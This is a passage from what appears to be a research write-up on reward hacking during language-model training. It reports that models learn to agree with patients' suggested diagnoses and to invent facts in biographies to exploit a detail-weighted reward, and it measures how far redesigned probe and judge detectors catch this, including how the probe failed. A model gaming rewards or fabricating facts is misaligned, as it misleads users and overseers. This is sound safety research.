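| Biographies | probe | no reduction | 9 points lower |
| Biographies | judge | no reduction | 86.2 points lower |

In the medical environment, each patient ends their question by suggesting a diagnosis, which is right half the time. A correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5, so a model that always agrees earns 0.75 on average. On the standard questions, the untrained model is right about 25% of the time, so ignoring the suggestion earns roughly 0.25. On the easier questions, ignoring the suggestion earns about 0.56, which reduces the advantage of always agreeing from 0.50 to 0.19.

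Both redesigned detectors reduced hacking to the level seen in training without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy. Undoing any one of the changes made the result worse, so each one contributed. Lowering the probe's threshold only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.93, raised its false-alarm rate from 10% to 48%, so the threshold needs checking on the model's own answers.

In the biography environment, the reward adds up scores for detail, factual correctness and writing quality, with detail counting double. The model exploits this loophole by inventing facts.

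| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Loophole closed | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole open, no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Redesigned judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Redesigned probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

Even with the redesigned judge, correctness reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 when the loophole was closed. A biography counted as a hack only if its correctness was below 0.20 and its detail above 0.70, so the definition excludes many inaccurate biographies.

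This environment also shows that measuring success with the loophole removed can mislead. With detail returned to its normal weight, the model trained without a detector had a total score of 1.46, and the one trained with the redesigned judge had 1.25. A developer who looked only at the total would have chosen the first model, which invents facts, a problem that is obvious from the separate scores.

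The redesigned probe mostly failed, and the easier prompts made its results slightly worse. It flagged new hacks about as often as honest biographies, so the biographies it didn't flag were roughly a random sample of everything the model wrote, and at least 77% of those were hacks. Checking the facts in three unflagged biographies would have revealed the problem 99% of the time.
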